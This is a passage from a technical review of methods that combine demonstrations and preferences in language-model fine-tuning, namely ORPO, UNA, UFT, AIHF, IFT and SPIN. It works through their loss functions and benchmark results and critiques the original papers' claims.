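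*RoseRAG* (2025) adapts ORPO for small models that answer from retrieved documents and adds a step that selects which pairs to train on. Under simplifying assumptions, it also derives the penalty's optimum, where an answer's odds are proportional to how often it is chosen divided by how often it is rejected. An answer chosen three times as often as it is rejected would have three times the odds of one chosen and rejected equally often. The optimum therefore depends on which answers the dataset contrasts, not only on which ones are good.

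### How later projects use it

Anyone comparing these projects has to check the notation, because $\lambda$ is named "beta" in the TRL library, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* shows, although it is not a temperature like the $\beta$ in DPO. The book's example also uses a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, one sixteenth of the 8 × 10⁻⁶ that Hong and colleagues used. At that rate, a base model might barely learn to answer in one epoch.

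*ORPO-Distill* (2025) uses ORPO to pass reasoning skills from one model to another of a different architecture. The chosen answer is a correct chain of reasoning and the rejected one an incorrect chain. The paper sets $\lambda = 1$, citing the original work for the view that a weight this large suits strong adaptation towards one line of reasoning. In the MT-Bench ablation, however, $\lambda = 1$ made Mistral worse at maths and reasoning. The higher weight may still suit this task, because the model should avoid incorrect chains of reasoning, whereas the rejected answers in UltraFeedback are often acceptable.

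Other projects apply ORPO to very short answers. *Multimodal Integrated Knowledge Transfer to Large Language Models through Preference Optimization* (2025) trains a model on pairs of diagnoses for the same patient, and *From Baselines to Preferences* (2026) tests ORPO on classifying texts about mental health. A diagnosis or a label may have only a few tokens, and the model can give a wrong one a probability close to 1. $1/(1-P)$ is then large and the odds differ most from the probabilities, so results from chat may not carry over. *From Baselines to Preferences* also warns that preference methods can be highly sensitive to how many examples each class has.

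*Edit Once, Update Everywhere* (2025) updates a fact in a model in one language and tries to carry the change over to another. In a test from English to Chinese, ORPO had the best average score, 86.41, and was better than the alternatives at leaving unrelated facts unchanged, while DPO made the model worse than SFT alone. The paper's explanation is that DPO lacks an NLL term. This fits what Pang and colleagues found, but it cannot fully explain the results, because Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also lacks an NLL term, improved the model about as much as contrastive preference optimisation, which has one. The paper applies ORPO after SFT, so its result supports keeping an imitation term during preference optimisation but does not support dropping the separate SFT stage.

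## Putting demonstrations and preferences into one reward objective

ORPO and DPO with an NLL term both add an imitation loss to a preference loss, and the developer has to choose how to weight the two. Other methods assume that people who write answers and people who compare them act on the same reward. Demonstrations and preference pairs are then both evidence about that reward, so a single objective can use both.

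The model that maximises the RLHF objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the reference model finds them equally likely, and $\beta = 1$. Someone who writes answers according to this formula produces the best one 67% of the time, the second 24% and the worst 9%. The same person would pick the best answer over the second 73% of the time if offered only those two, which is the Bradley-Terry probability for a reward difference of 1. A demonstration is therefore the same kind of choice as a preference, but made among all possible answers instead of two.

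### UNA: fitting probabilities to scores

UFT takes its loss from an earlier method, UNA (unified alignment), which can train on single scored answers. DPO needs pairs to cancel the $\beta \log Z(x)$ term in its reward formula. UNA leaves that term out and fits the implicit reward $\hat r_\theta(y)$ directly to the score. As Wang, Bi and colleagues acknowledge in *UNA* (2024), this is the special case of DPO's formula in which $Z(x) = 1$.

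Real scores rarely satisfy that condition. For example, suppose a prompt has two possible answers, each with a reference probability of 0.5, with scores of 1 and 0 and $\beta = 1$. RLHF's optimum gives the better answer a probability of 0.73. Minimising the squared difference between implicit reward and score gives it 0.66, because no two probabilities that sum to one can match both scores. UNA therefore does not generally reach the RLHF optimum, although its derivation starts from the same objective.

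With preference pairs, UNA is identical to DPO. With yes/no labels, it beat DPO and KTO on all seven benchmarks for Mistral 7B, but DPO beat it on six of the seven for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Scores from the HelpSteer2 dataset produced larger gains, but those runs also used a learning rate six times as high as the others. An online version of UNA, which scores fresh answers during training, took 6.5 hours compared with about 8 for PPO, with very similar benchmark results.

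### UFT: demonstrations as perfect scores

Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *UFT*, extend UNA to demonstrations by giving each one a score of 1, the highest possible. Demonstrations and scored answers can then go into one dataset and through one loss. For a demonstration, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\big(\sigma(\hat r_\theta(y)) - 1\big)^2\Big].$$

At the first step the implicit reward is 0, so the sigmoid is 0.5 and the loss is 0.25. The table follows one demonstration from there with $\beta = 0.01$, as in the experiments. The last column shows how strongly the loss pushes up the answer's log-probability. Under SFT with the summed NLL, this strength is 1.

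| Log-ratio to the reference | Sigmoid | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.0025 |
| 50 | 0.62 | 0.143 | 0.0018 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.072 | 0.0011 |
| 220 | 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.0002 |

For the sigmoid to reach 0.9, the log-ratio must be about 220, which makes the answer roughly $10^{95}$ times more probable than under the reference model. A 400-token answer can reach this if its mean log-probability rises by 0.55 per token, but a short answer can't. If the reference model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.2, the log-ratio cannot exceed 1.61, and even a model that is certain of the answer has a loss of 0.246.

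The same formula handles a scored answer, with the score replacing the 1. A score of 0.5 then means that the reference probability is already right. At the first step, an answer scored 0.75 gets half the upward push of a demonstration, and one scored 0.25 is pushed down by that same amount. HelpSteer2 has human ratings from 0 to 4 for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. If the normalisation divides the combined rating by its maximum, training makes any answer that averages more than 2 more likely, including many that lost their comparison. Training on such scores is therefore partly imitation, with better answers counting for more.

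*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that UNA's implicit reward can grow without limit when the reference model gives a good answer almost no probability. The sigmoid in UFT limits this problem because the loss flattens out as the reward grows.

Before UFT, ULMA (unified language model alignment) combined demonstrations with "point-wise" preferences, meaning judgements of one answer at a time. Cai, Song and colleagues proposed ULMA in 2023, and *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) cites it.

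### Whether this replaces supervised fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues offer what they call a heuristic proof that UFT can replace SFT. Their loss drives the implicit reward towards infinity, and since $\beta$ and the reference are fixed, this maximises the probability of the demonstration, as SFT does. The implicit reward can't reach infinity, because no probability exceeds 1, but the loss always falls as the demonstration becomes more likely, so UFT and SFT both favour raising its probability.

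They also claim that UFT improves on SFT by keeping the model close to the pretrained one. This is harder to accept, because the loss contains no penalty for moving away from the reference. The loss only pushes a demonstration's probability up, never down, and the reference only affects how quickly that push fades. With $\beta = 0.01$ it fades slowly, and still has 71% of its initial strength after the answer has become $e^{50}$ times more likely. Until then, UFT on demonstrations is close to SFT with the loss multiplied by a small constant, which the usual optimisers largely cancel.

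The experiments fit this reading. Wang and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on 20,000 UltraChat examples, starting from the raw Mistral 7B. UFT beat SFT on eight of twelve benchmarks and averaged 64.25 on the six older ones, compared with 63.17 for SFT. Nearly all of that difference came from GSM8K, where UFT scored 45.57 and SFT 39.65. But the SFT run used a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and the UFT run $3\times10^{-5}$. In the appendix, SFT at $3\times10^{-5}$ scores 44.47 on GSM8K, so most of the advantage disappears when the learning rates match. SFT's average across all twelve benchmarks was also slightly higher at $3\times10^{-5}$ than at $10^{-4}$.

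Wang and colleagues say that UFT beats SFT in ten of fourteen comparisons on Qwen 32B. Their tables show seven wins, two ties and five losses, most of them by less than a point. These results support UFT as a workable substitute for SFT, but not as a better one.

### UFT against the sequential pipeline

The main experiment adds 20,000 scored answers from HelpSteer2. UFT trains on the merged dataset from the raw model. The sequential baselines start from the SFT model and then run DPO, KTO or UNA on HelpSteer2. TruthfulQA here is the MC2 version. The last two columns come from AlpacaEval:

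| Mistral 7B | IFEval | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Mean answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 23.22 | 42.58 | 3.15 | 0.31 | 6,554 |
| SFT | 29.50 | 51.06 | 6.33 | 8.07 | 908 |
| SFT, then DPO | 26.64 | 47.83 | 4.81 | 1.05 | 5,654 |
| SFT, then KTO | 25.17 | 49.67 | 4.76 | 0.64 | 6,215 |
| SFT, then UNA | 26.82 | 49.54 | 5.24 | 1.34 | 4,945 |
| UFT | 46.03 | 54.05 | 6.78 | 8.28 | 1,317 |

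UFT beats the best sequential model by 19 points on IFEval and 4 on TruthfulQA. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the second training stage damaging what the model learned in the first.

The other columns suggest a simpler cause, which is that the second stage was badly trained. The sequential models wrote answers five to seven times as long as the SFT model's, almost as long as the raw model's, and lost more than a point on MT-Bench. Zephyr, which also started from Mistral 7B, gained on MT-Bench when DPO followed SFT, so a second stage that removes almost all of the first stage's win rate is probably not typical of the pipeline.

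Results in *UNA* strengthen this suspicion. Wang and colleagues trained the raw Mistral 7B on HelpSteer2 scores alone, without demonstrations, and it reached 37.25 on IFEval and 55.09 on TruthfulQA. The sequential model, trained with SFT and then UNA on the same dataset, reached only 26.82 and 49.54. SFT raised both scores by itself, so it is hard to see why doing it first would leave the model ten points lower on IFEval. A low learning rate in the second stage could explain the gap. The *UNA* runs on yes/no labels used one sixth of the learning rate and scored 26.49 and 48.33, close to the sequential model. *UFT* gives no settings for its sequential runs, so this explanation is a guess.

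The same comparison shows that little of UFT's success depends on merging. Training on HelpSteer2 scores alone brought the raw model slightly above UFT on TruthfulQA and gave it 14 of the 23 points that UFT gained on IFEval. The demonstrations may have supplied the other nine, although the *UNA* run used a larger LoRA adapter (rank 32 instead of 16). When Wang and colleagues added yes/no labels from a newer dataset, HelpSteer3, the model beat UFT on both tests, again without demonstrations, scoring 51.28 on IFEval and 64.62 on TruthfulQA.

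Qwen 32B makes a fairer test, because its second stage worked:

| Qwen 32B | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MT-Bench | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47.48 | 58.81 | 87.38 | 7.85 | 8.34 |
| SFT, then DPO | 47.48 | 58.54 | 85.67 | 8.64 | 9.83 |
| SFT, then KTO | 53.03 | 59.77 | 85.56 | 8.58 | 10.17 |
| SFT, then UNA | 57.33 | 62.74 | 92.08 | 8.57 | 13.75 |
| UFT | 64.05 | 66.70 | 90.68 | 8.67 | 13.79 |

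(In the source, the IFEval table labels the last three of these models "Mistral", evidently by mistake.)

The fourth and fifth rows use the same scored data and apply the same loss to it. The sequential model scores 1.4 points higher on GSM8K, while UFT scores 6.7 points higher on IFEval and 4.0 higher on TruthfulQA. Chat quality is nearly equal. Wang and colleagues conclude that forgetting shrinks as models grow, but SFT followed by UNA improved on SFT in all five columns, so these results show hardly any forgetting. Comparing two models with unreported settings also can't separate the effect of size from that of tuning. The results show a moderate advantage for UFT on two tests, based on single runs.

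### How much of each kind of data

Since UFT has no weight between two losses, the number of examples of each kind takes its place. Wang and colleagues kept the 20,000 HelpSteer2 answers fixed and varied the number of UltraChat examples, again with Mistral 7B:

| UltraChat examples | Share of scored data (%) | IFEval | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
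| 16,000 | 56 | 44.21 | 56.69 | 6.25 | 7.90 |
| 20,000 | 50 | 46.03 | 54.05 | 6.78 | 8.28 |
| 32,000 | 38 | 46.76 | 54.38 | 6.54 | 8.23 |
| 65,000 | 24 | 41.91 | 52.35 | 6.30 | 9.92 |
| 130,000 | 13 | 44.20 | 50.17 | 6.83 | 7.43 |
| 260,000 | 7 | 45.80 | 50.17 | 6.45 | 6.85 |

The TruthfulQA score falls as the share of demonstrations grows. With 260,000 demonstrations, it is about a point below the score UFT reached on 20,000 demonstrations and no scored data. But the IFEval score stays above 41 throughout, compared with 28.89 for UFT on demonstrations alone, so even a 7% share of scored answers was enough for most of the gain.

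More demonstrations did not improve chat quality either. MT-Bench and the win rate fluctuate with no clear trend, which gives a rough idea of how much a result can vary between runs. The larger mixtures contain more data in total, so the table can't separate the effect of the proportion from that of longer training.

### AIHF: learning the reward model from both

UFT assigns every demonstration the same score. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, instead learn the reward from both kinds of data. Their method, Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), keeps RLHF's separate reward model $r_\phi$ but trains it on demonstrations as well as preference pairs:

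$$\max_\phi\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi_\phi(y\mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Here $\pi_\phi$ is the best language model for the reward $r_\phi$ under the usual KL penalty, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on the demonstrations. The first term trains the reward so that $\pi_\phi$ is likely to write the demonstrations, and the second is ordinary reward modelling.

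This looks hard to optimise, because every change to the reward changes the best model. But the best model's form is known, and for whole answers the gradient of its log-probability is

$$\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\phi}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y')\big]\Big).$$

A step along this gradient raises the reward of the demonstration and lowers the reward of the model's current answers, which therefore serve as the rejected answers. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) trains a reward model on these pairs of demonstrations and model answers, without preference data.

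AIHF repeats three steps:

1. Improve the language model against the current reward, for example with PPO.
2. Draw a demonstration, a new answer from the model and a preference pair.
3. Update the reward model on all of them.

In standard RLHF, the reward model finishes training before the language model starts to change, so it may inaccurately score the new kinds of answers that appear later. AIHF keeps correcting the reward model on new answers. In a small test on film reviews, with 1,000 demonstrations and 1,000 preference pairs, AIHF's reward scores for the final model's output matched the distribution of the true scores much better than RLHF's did.

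Li and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient of the objective shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ rounds. The method is therefore guaranteed to approach a stationary point, which may not be the best solution. The proof assumes that the language model is updated exactly in each round, but PPO only approximates this update.

They test two versions that need less compute and drop the separate reward model. Direct AIHF adds the NLL of separate demonstrations to the DPO loss, which gives essentially the loss that Liu, Lu and colleagues derived from worst-case rewards. Self-Play AIHF replaces the NLL with a second DPO loss, in which the demonstration is the chosen answer and the model's own answer is the rejected one.

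### The statistical case against stages

Li and colleagues argue that running SFT and then RLHF combines demonstrations and preferences badly. In a model with a fixed list of answers, SFT learns how often each answer appears in the demonstrations. RLHF then multiplies these frequencies by a factor derived from the preferences, however few comparisons there are. AIHF instead weights each source by its amount of data.

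The first two rows of the table are their examples, in which the two answers, A and B, are equally good. The third row applies the same formulas to a case they do not discuss. The last three columns give the probability of answer A, which should be 0.5 in the first two rows.

| Demonstrations of A and B | Comparisons won by A and B | SFT | RLHF | AIHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 6 and 4 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
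| 6 and 4 | 50 and 50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 50 and 50 | 90 and 10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

In the first row, ten noisy comparisons override a hundred demonstrations. A developer could reduce this error by making the KL penalty five times as strong in the reinforcement learning step, which would bring RLHF's answer down to 0.52. Changing the penalty doesn't help in the second row, where the noise comes from the SFT stage and the preferences contain nothing to correct it.

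The argument assumes that demonstrations and comparisons reflect the same reward. In the third row, people write A and B equally often but prefer A nine times out of ten. If both sources do reflect one reward, 0.70 is a sensible compromise. But writers may produce B only because it is easier to write. In that case the comparisons are better evidence, and pooling them with the demonstrations makes the model worse.

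Their other example concerns missing data. The demonstrations cover roughly the first 45 of 50 possible answers, while the comparisons cover all 50. SFT gives the missing answers a probability of zero. RLHF multiplies by that zero, so it can't restore them, but AIHF can. The example favours AIHF, since it uses 200 comparisons for every pair of answers, or 245,000 in all, against 2,000 demonstrations. Also, SFT on a real language model never reduces a probability to exactly zero.

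### Results and cost

The strongest results come from Pythia-1B on HH-RLHF, with 10,000 chosen answers as the demonstrations. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the outputs, and the figures are averages over three trials:

| Preference pairs | DPO | RLHF | Direct AIHF | Self-Play AIHF | AIHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.463 | 0.710 | 0.752 | 0.640 | 1.167 |
| 10,000 | 0.474 | 0.896 | 0.798 | 0.674 | 1.190 |

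Doubling the number of pairs raised RLHF's score by 0.19 and AIHF's by 0.02. This fits the pooling argument, since demonstrations should matter most when comparisons are scarce. With 10,000 pairs, AIHF still leads by well over the reported spread of about 0.1. However, the score's units are arbitrary, and no person judged the answers.

For the larger test, Li and colleagues used about 208,000 UltraChat demonstrations and 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They started from Zephyr's SFT model, which had already been trained on UltraChat, so AIHF did not replace the first stage here. They could not run the PPO version on their eight 40-gigabyte GPUs, so they generated several answers to each prompt with the model, used the reward model to select the best and the worst, and trained on that pair with DPO.

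| Mistral 7B | TruthfulQA (MC2) | GSM8K | MMLU | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model (start) | 42.96 | 39.88 | 59.72 | 59.46 |
| Zephyr | 55.18 | 33.51 | 59.76 | 61.68 |
| DPO | 53.17 | 39.20 | 59.41 | 63.19 |
| Direct AIHF | 60.03 | 39.80 | 60.02 | 64.29 |
| Self-Play AIHF | 58.29 | 44.20 | 58.66 | 64.50 |
| AIHF | 58.38 | 40.56 | 60.18 | 64.75 |

AIHF beats DPO by 1.6 points on average, and more than half of that gain comes from TruthfulQA. Li and colleagues call Zephyr the RLHF model, but its second stage was DPO, so the table contains no RLHF baseline with a separate reward model. It also contains no chat test. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) likewise reports that AIHF did best across downstream tasks.

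An ablation gives reason to doubt that the demonstrations explain Direct AIHF's lead over plain DPO. With weights of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 on the NLL term, Direct AIHF averaged 63.46, 63.80 and 64.28, so it did best when the demonstrations counted least. If $\beta$ was 0.1, DPO's initial push on a chosen answer was 500 times as strong as the NLL term's at the smallest weight. A term that weak is unlikely to account for the 1.1-point lead, and some other difference between the two runs seems a better explanation.

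The reward model itself did improve on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks pairs of answers correctly. Its average accuracy rose from 71.15% with preferences alone to 72.63% with both kinds of data. The whole gain came from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 69.22% to 76.75%. Accuracy changed little on safety and fell by about a point on the two chat categories.

Li and colleagues warn that joint learning may take significantly more computation than training in stages. Each round needs new answers from the language model and updates to two models instead of one. They report no training times, but at 7 billion parameters the full method scored less than half a point above Direct AIHF, which needs no reward model or sampling.

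## IFT and other methods that use demonstrations alone

AIHF and most uses of UFT need preference pairs or scores as well as demonstrations. Intuitive Fine-Tuning (IFT) aims for the benefits of preference optimisation using only demonstrations, a single loss and no reference model. *Intuitive Fine-Tuning* (Hua, Qi and colleagues, 2024) motivates the method with a weakness of SFT that arises when the model has to write an answer by itself.

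### Training on correct text only

During SFT, the model predicts each token from the prompt and the correct tokens before it. When it answers a user, it continues from its own earlier tokens, which may be wrong. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Suppose a demonstration reads "It is Canberra, which lies inland". SFT trains the model to write "which lies inland" after "Canberra", even if the model itself would have written "Sydney", and doesn't train it to continue after "Sydney". Small error rates add up over a long answer, so a model that goes wrong at 1% of tokens writes 100 tokens without an error only 37% of the time.

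Hua and colleagues compare SFT to a student who checks the answer key after every step instead of finishing the question first. They divide alignment into preference estimation, which means finding out what the model would write given only the prompt, and transition optimisation, which means changing the next-token probabilities until the path from the prompt leads to the answer people want. PPO estimates the model's preferences well because the model writes whole answers during training. DPO also does well if the rejected answers come from the current model, but less well with off-policy pairs. SFT estimates preferences worst because it uses only the model's predictions along the demonstration.

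Hua and colleagues are wrong in one part of this argument, the claim that SFT overestimates the model by treating it as certain to reach each intermediate point of the demonstration. The summed SFT loss is minus the logarithm of the product of the demonstration's token probabilities, and that product is the probability of writing the whole demonstration. SFT therefore trains the full path from the prompt to the end of the answer, but it doesn't train the model's behaviour after a token that is not in the demonstration.

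### Blending the model's guesses into its input

IFT exposes the model to its own guesses in three steps:

1. The model reads the demonstration as in SFT, but without computing gradients, and the program records the most likely token at each position.
2. The program mixes the input vector (embedding) of each correct token $y_i$ with that of the model's guess $\hat y_i$:
$$e_i = (1-\mu)\,E(y_i) + \mu\,E(\hat y_i).$$
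3. The model reads the blended sequence and predicts the correct next tokens from it.

Hua and colleagues set $\mu$ to 0.2. If the model guesses correctly, the blend changes nothing. If it guesses "Sydney" where the demonstration has "Canberra", the input for the next prediction is 80% "Canberra" and 20% "Sydney".

IFT exposes the model to its own errors only to a limited extent. The model makes each guess from a correct prefix, never from an earlier mistake, so errors can't build up as they do in real generation. Scheduled sampling, a 2015 technique for the same problem, replaces some correct input tokens with tokens the model has just produced, and does so more often as training proceeds, so one error can lead to another. But it has to generate the sequence step by step, whereas IFT processes all positions in parallel.

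Both methods keep the demonstration's next token as the target even when it no longer fits the preceding text. After "Sydney", the words "which lies inland" are false, and training a model to write them anyway teaches it to ignore its previous word. IFT's blend reduces the contradiction because the correct token dominates the input, but for the same reason it trains the model less to recover from mistakes.

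The first step requires an extra forward pass, which would typically make each training step a quarter or a third longer. Hua and colleagues nevertheless report training times of about 20 hours for both SFT and IFT on 60,000 demonstrations.

### How much each token counts

The other change is to the loss. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model gives the $i$-th correct token, counting from zero, when it reads the blended input. The printed loss for one demonstration is

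$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IFT}} = -\sum_{n=0}^{N}\sum_{i=n}^{N}\log p_i .$$

Hua and colleagues present the inner sum as a way to make each position take account of later tokens, which they expect to help with reasoning and factual accuracy. But token $i$ appears in the inner sum once for each $n$ from 0 to $i$, so the loss is simply

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IFT}} = -\sum_{i=0}^{N}(i+1)\log p_i .$$

This is a weighted SFT loss on blended inputs. In a 200-token answer, the last token counts 200 times as much as the first. This weighting is an odd way to encourage foresight, because the early tokens affect everything after them but count least.

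The weights seem to come from a mistake in the derivation. Hua and colleagues start from the probability of reaching position $n$ from the prompt, which depends on the tokens before $n$. They assume that a human would write the demonstration with probability 1, then replace this 1 with the model's probability of the whole answer, which is far lower. That substitution turns a sum over earlier tokens into a sum over later ones, and without it the first tokens would have the largest weights.

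The code in the appendix uses a different weighting again. Each token's weight is the sum of its own loss and the later losses, with a decay factor of 0.95 per step, and the program rescales the weights to average 1. The table compares the two schemes for a short answer in which only "Canberra" is hard to predict, with both sets of weights rescaled:

| Token | Loss | Weight in the formula | Weight in the code |
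|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.32 |
| is | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.31 |
| Canberra | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.30 |
| . | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.08 |

The code comes closer to the stated aim, because it emphasises the tokens that lead up to a difficult one. But Hua and colleagues can't have run exactly this code, because its final loss uses the probabilities from the first pass, which has no gradients, so the model would learn nothing. They presumably meant to use the probabilities from the blended pass, which the loss ignores. Anyone reproducing IFT has to guess this and also choose between weightings that favour opposite ends of the answer.

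### The claimed link to reinforcement learning

In the Bellman equation from reinforcement learning, the value of a state equals the reward for the best next action plus the discounted value of the state that action leads to. Hua and colleagues claim that IFT implicitly satisfies this equation, which would bring it closer to RLHF.

The IFT paper defines the value of a position as the probability of writing the rest of the demonstration from there. If the last three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the values are 0.36, 0.72 and 0.9, and each one is the token's own probability times the next value. This is the ordinary rule for multiplying probabilities, which also holds for SFT. To make it look like the Bellman equation, the paper sets the reward to $(1-\gamma)$ times the next value, where $\gamma$ is the discount. Adding $\gamma$ times the next value then gives the next value,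 whatever $\gamma$ is, so the reward adds no information about which answers are good. The Bellman equation also needs the best action, while the loss uses the demonstration's token, which may not be the one the model considers best. The claimed link is therefore no reason to expect IFT to behave like RLHF.

### Results on Mistral 7B

Hua and colleagues tested IFT in two settings. In the first, training starts from the base Mistral 7B model. DPO uses 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs, while SFT and IFT use 60,000 UltraFeedback answers and 60,000 UltraChat demonstrations, so that all three methods train on the same number of answers. In the second, training on UltraFeedback starts from a model that has already been through SFT on UltraChat.

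| Mistral 7B | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | Average of five tests | AlpacaEval 1 (%) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 55.57 | 42.84 | 56.49 | 58.65 | 82.56 | 8.67 |
| DPO | 47.98 | 43.89 | 61.86 | 58.28 | 74.00 | 8.58 |
| IFT | 57.65 | 44.73 | 56.74 | 59.61 | 85.18 | 13.27 |
| SFT, then SFT | 48.59 | 43.06 | 58.10 | 56.99 | 86.34 | 7.14 |
| SFT, then DPO | 46.39 | 41.47 | 63.91 | 57.52 | 91.62 | 13.72 |
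| SFT, then IFT | 52.39 | 43.82 | 58.36 | 58.22 | 88.37 | 14.34 |

(The average also includes MMLU and WinoGrande, a test of common sense.)

IFT from the raw model averages 2.1 points more than SFT followed by DPO, mainly because it is 11.3 points ahead on TruthfulQA. But plain SFT on the same data is 9.2 points ahead on that benchmark, so more than four fifths of the gain comes from the choice of data. Models first trained on the full UltraChat set all did worse on TruthfulQA, which matches the fall that Wang, Bi and colleagues saw in UFT as the share of UltraChat grew. On GSM8K, IFT leads SFT by 1.9 points, but this lead could be due to chance, because with about 1,300 test problems each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

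The chat results are better evidence for the method. On AlpacaEval 2, IFT beats SFT on the same demonstrations by 4.6 points when training starts from the raw model, and doubles the score of a second round of SFT when the model has already been through one. That brings it close to DPO without any rejected answers. Hua and colleagues did not test the blended inputs and the token weights separately, so the experiments don't show which is responsible. All methods used the same learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, one fortieth of the rate in Zephyr's SFT stage, and this may have suited some methods better than others.

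For each method, Hua and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the best average score. If that average came from these same tests, choosing checkpoints this way inflates all the results and makes the smaller differences between methods less reliable. They also reran ORPO, which scored below IFT in most columns.

DPO does better than IFT on ARC-Challenge and MMLU. Hua and colleagues attribute this to the format, since multiple-choice tests compare the probabilities of complete options, while IFT trains token by token. When they turned ARC-Challenge into a generation task, DPO went from leading IFT to trailing it by 0.6 points when training started from the raw model, but still led by 0.6 points when training followed SFT. The explanation also fits TruthfulQA poorly, because IFT has its largest advantage there even though the Open LLM Leaderboard's version of that test is multiple choice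 too.

The main claim in the 2024 abstract of *Intuitive Fine-Tuning* compared IFT with sequential recipes that combine SFT and preference optimisation. When Hua, Qi and colleagues (2025) published the paper at the ACL conference, the abstract instead compared IFT with SFT and some typical preference optimisation methods.

### The Frozen Lake test

The ideal language model is unknown, so Hua and colleagues also tested the methods on a game with a known best strategy. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a grid of ice to reach a gift without falling into a hole. They trained a two-layer network with each method. SFT and IFT learned from one optimal route, while DPO and ORPO also had a worse route as the rejected example. The network trained with DPO ended up closest to the optimal one. IFT was slightly further away, and ORPO and SFT were much further.

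"Closest" refers to the average squared difference between the networks' weights. This is a poor measure of strategy, because two networks with very different weights can make identical moves, and a small change in weights can send the agent into a hole. Comparing their moves would have been more informative. The game still illustrates the intended mechanism, since SFT trains only on the squares along the optimal route, while IFT's blended inputs cover some of the squares around it.

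Hua and colleagues acknowledge that they tested IFT mainly on Mistral 7B and with limited data, so its behaviour on larger or different models is unknown.

### SPIN: the model's own answers as the rejected ones

Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN) exposes the model to complete answers of its own. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start from an SFT model and repeat a simple round:

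1. The current model $\pi_t$ writes an answer $y'$ to each prompt in the SFT dataset.
2. The dataset's demonstration $y$ becomes the chosen answer and $y'$ the rejected one.
3. A copy of the model trains on these pairs, with $\pi_t$ as the frozen reference, and replaces $\pi_t$ in the next round.

*NeMo-Aligner* (2024), a paper on a software toolkit for alignment, describes SPIN's loss as identical to DPO's. Chen and colleagues call SPIN fundamentally different from DPO because it needs no preference data and runs in rounds. Both are right, because SPIN's novelty is in where its pairs come from.

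SPIN assumes that the demonstration is better than the model's answer, without anyone judging the two. This is usually true at first, but when the model's answer is as good or better, SPIN still trains the model against it. Chen and colleagues prove that these updates cancel out and training stops once the model produces answers with the same frequencies as the dataset. SFT has the same optimum, so the quality of the demonstrations limits both methods.

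The route can be unstable. If each round trained to its exact optimum, the next model would be

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the frequency of each answer in the demonstrations. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers that appear 60% and 40% of the time, and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. With $\beta = 1$, one round takes the first answer to exactly 0.6. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value in most of the experiments, it overshoots to 0.98. With $\beta = 5$, it moves only to 0.52. Short rounds at a low learning rate stop well before the optimum, which limits the overshoot, and Chen and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 5 for the last round, when the model was close to convergence.

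They started from an SFT version of Mistral 7B trained on UltraChat and used 50,000 of the same prompts. The table shows results on the Open LLM Leaderboard:

| Mistral 7B | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MMLU | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model (start) | 43.73 | 26.76 | 60.92 | 58.14 |
| One more epoch of SFT | 44.39 | 25.85 | 57.89 | 57.23 |
| SPIN, one round | 49.18 | 35.10 | 60.03 | 60.80 |
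| SPIN, two rounds | 55.17 | 35.78 | 59.34 | 62.12 |
| SPIN, four rounds | 54.90 | 38.97 | 59.99 | 63.16 |
| DPO on UltraFeedback | 55.19 | 33.43 | 58.52 | 61.31 |
| SPIN, four rounds, then DPO | 60.07 | 37.98 | 59.68 | 64.05 |

The most useful control is the second row, where more SFT on UltraChat lowered the average by almost a point. SPIN raised it by 5 points using a quarter of the same dataset. The model could evidently learn more from these demonstrations, but only when training compared them with its own answers. Fresh answers also mattered, since training longer on the first round's answers did not match a second round with new ones.

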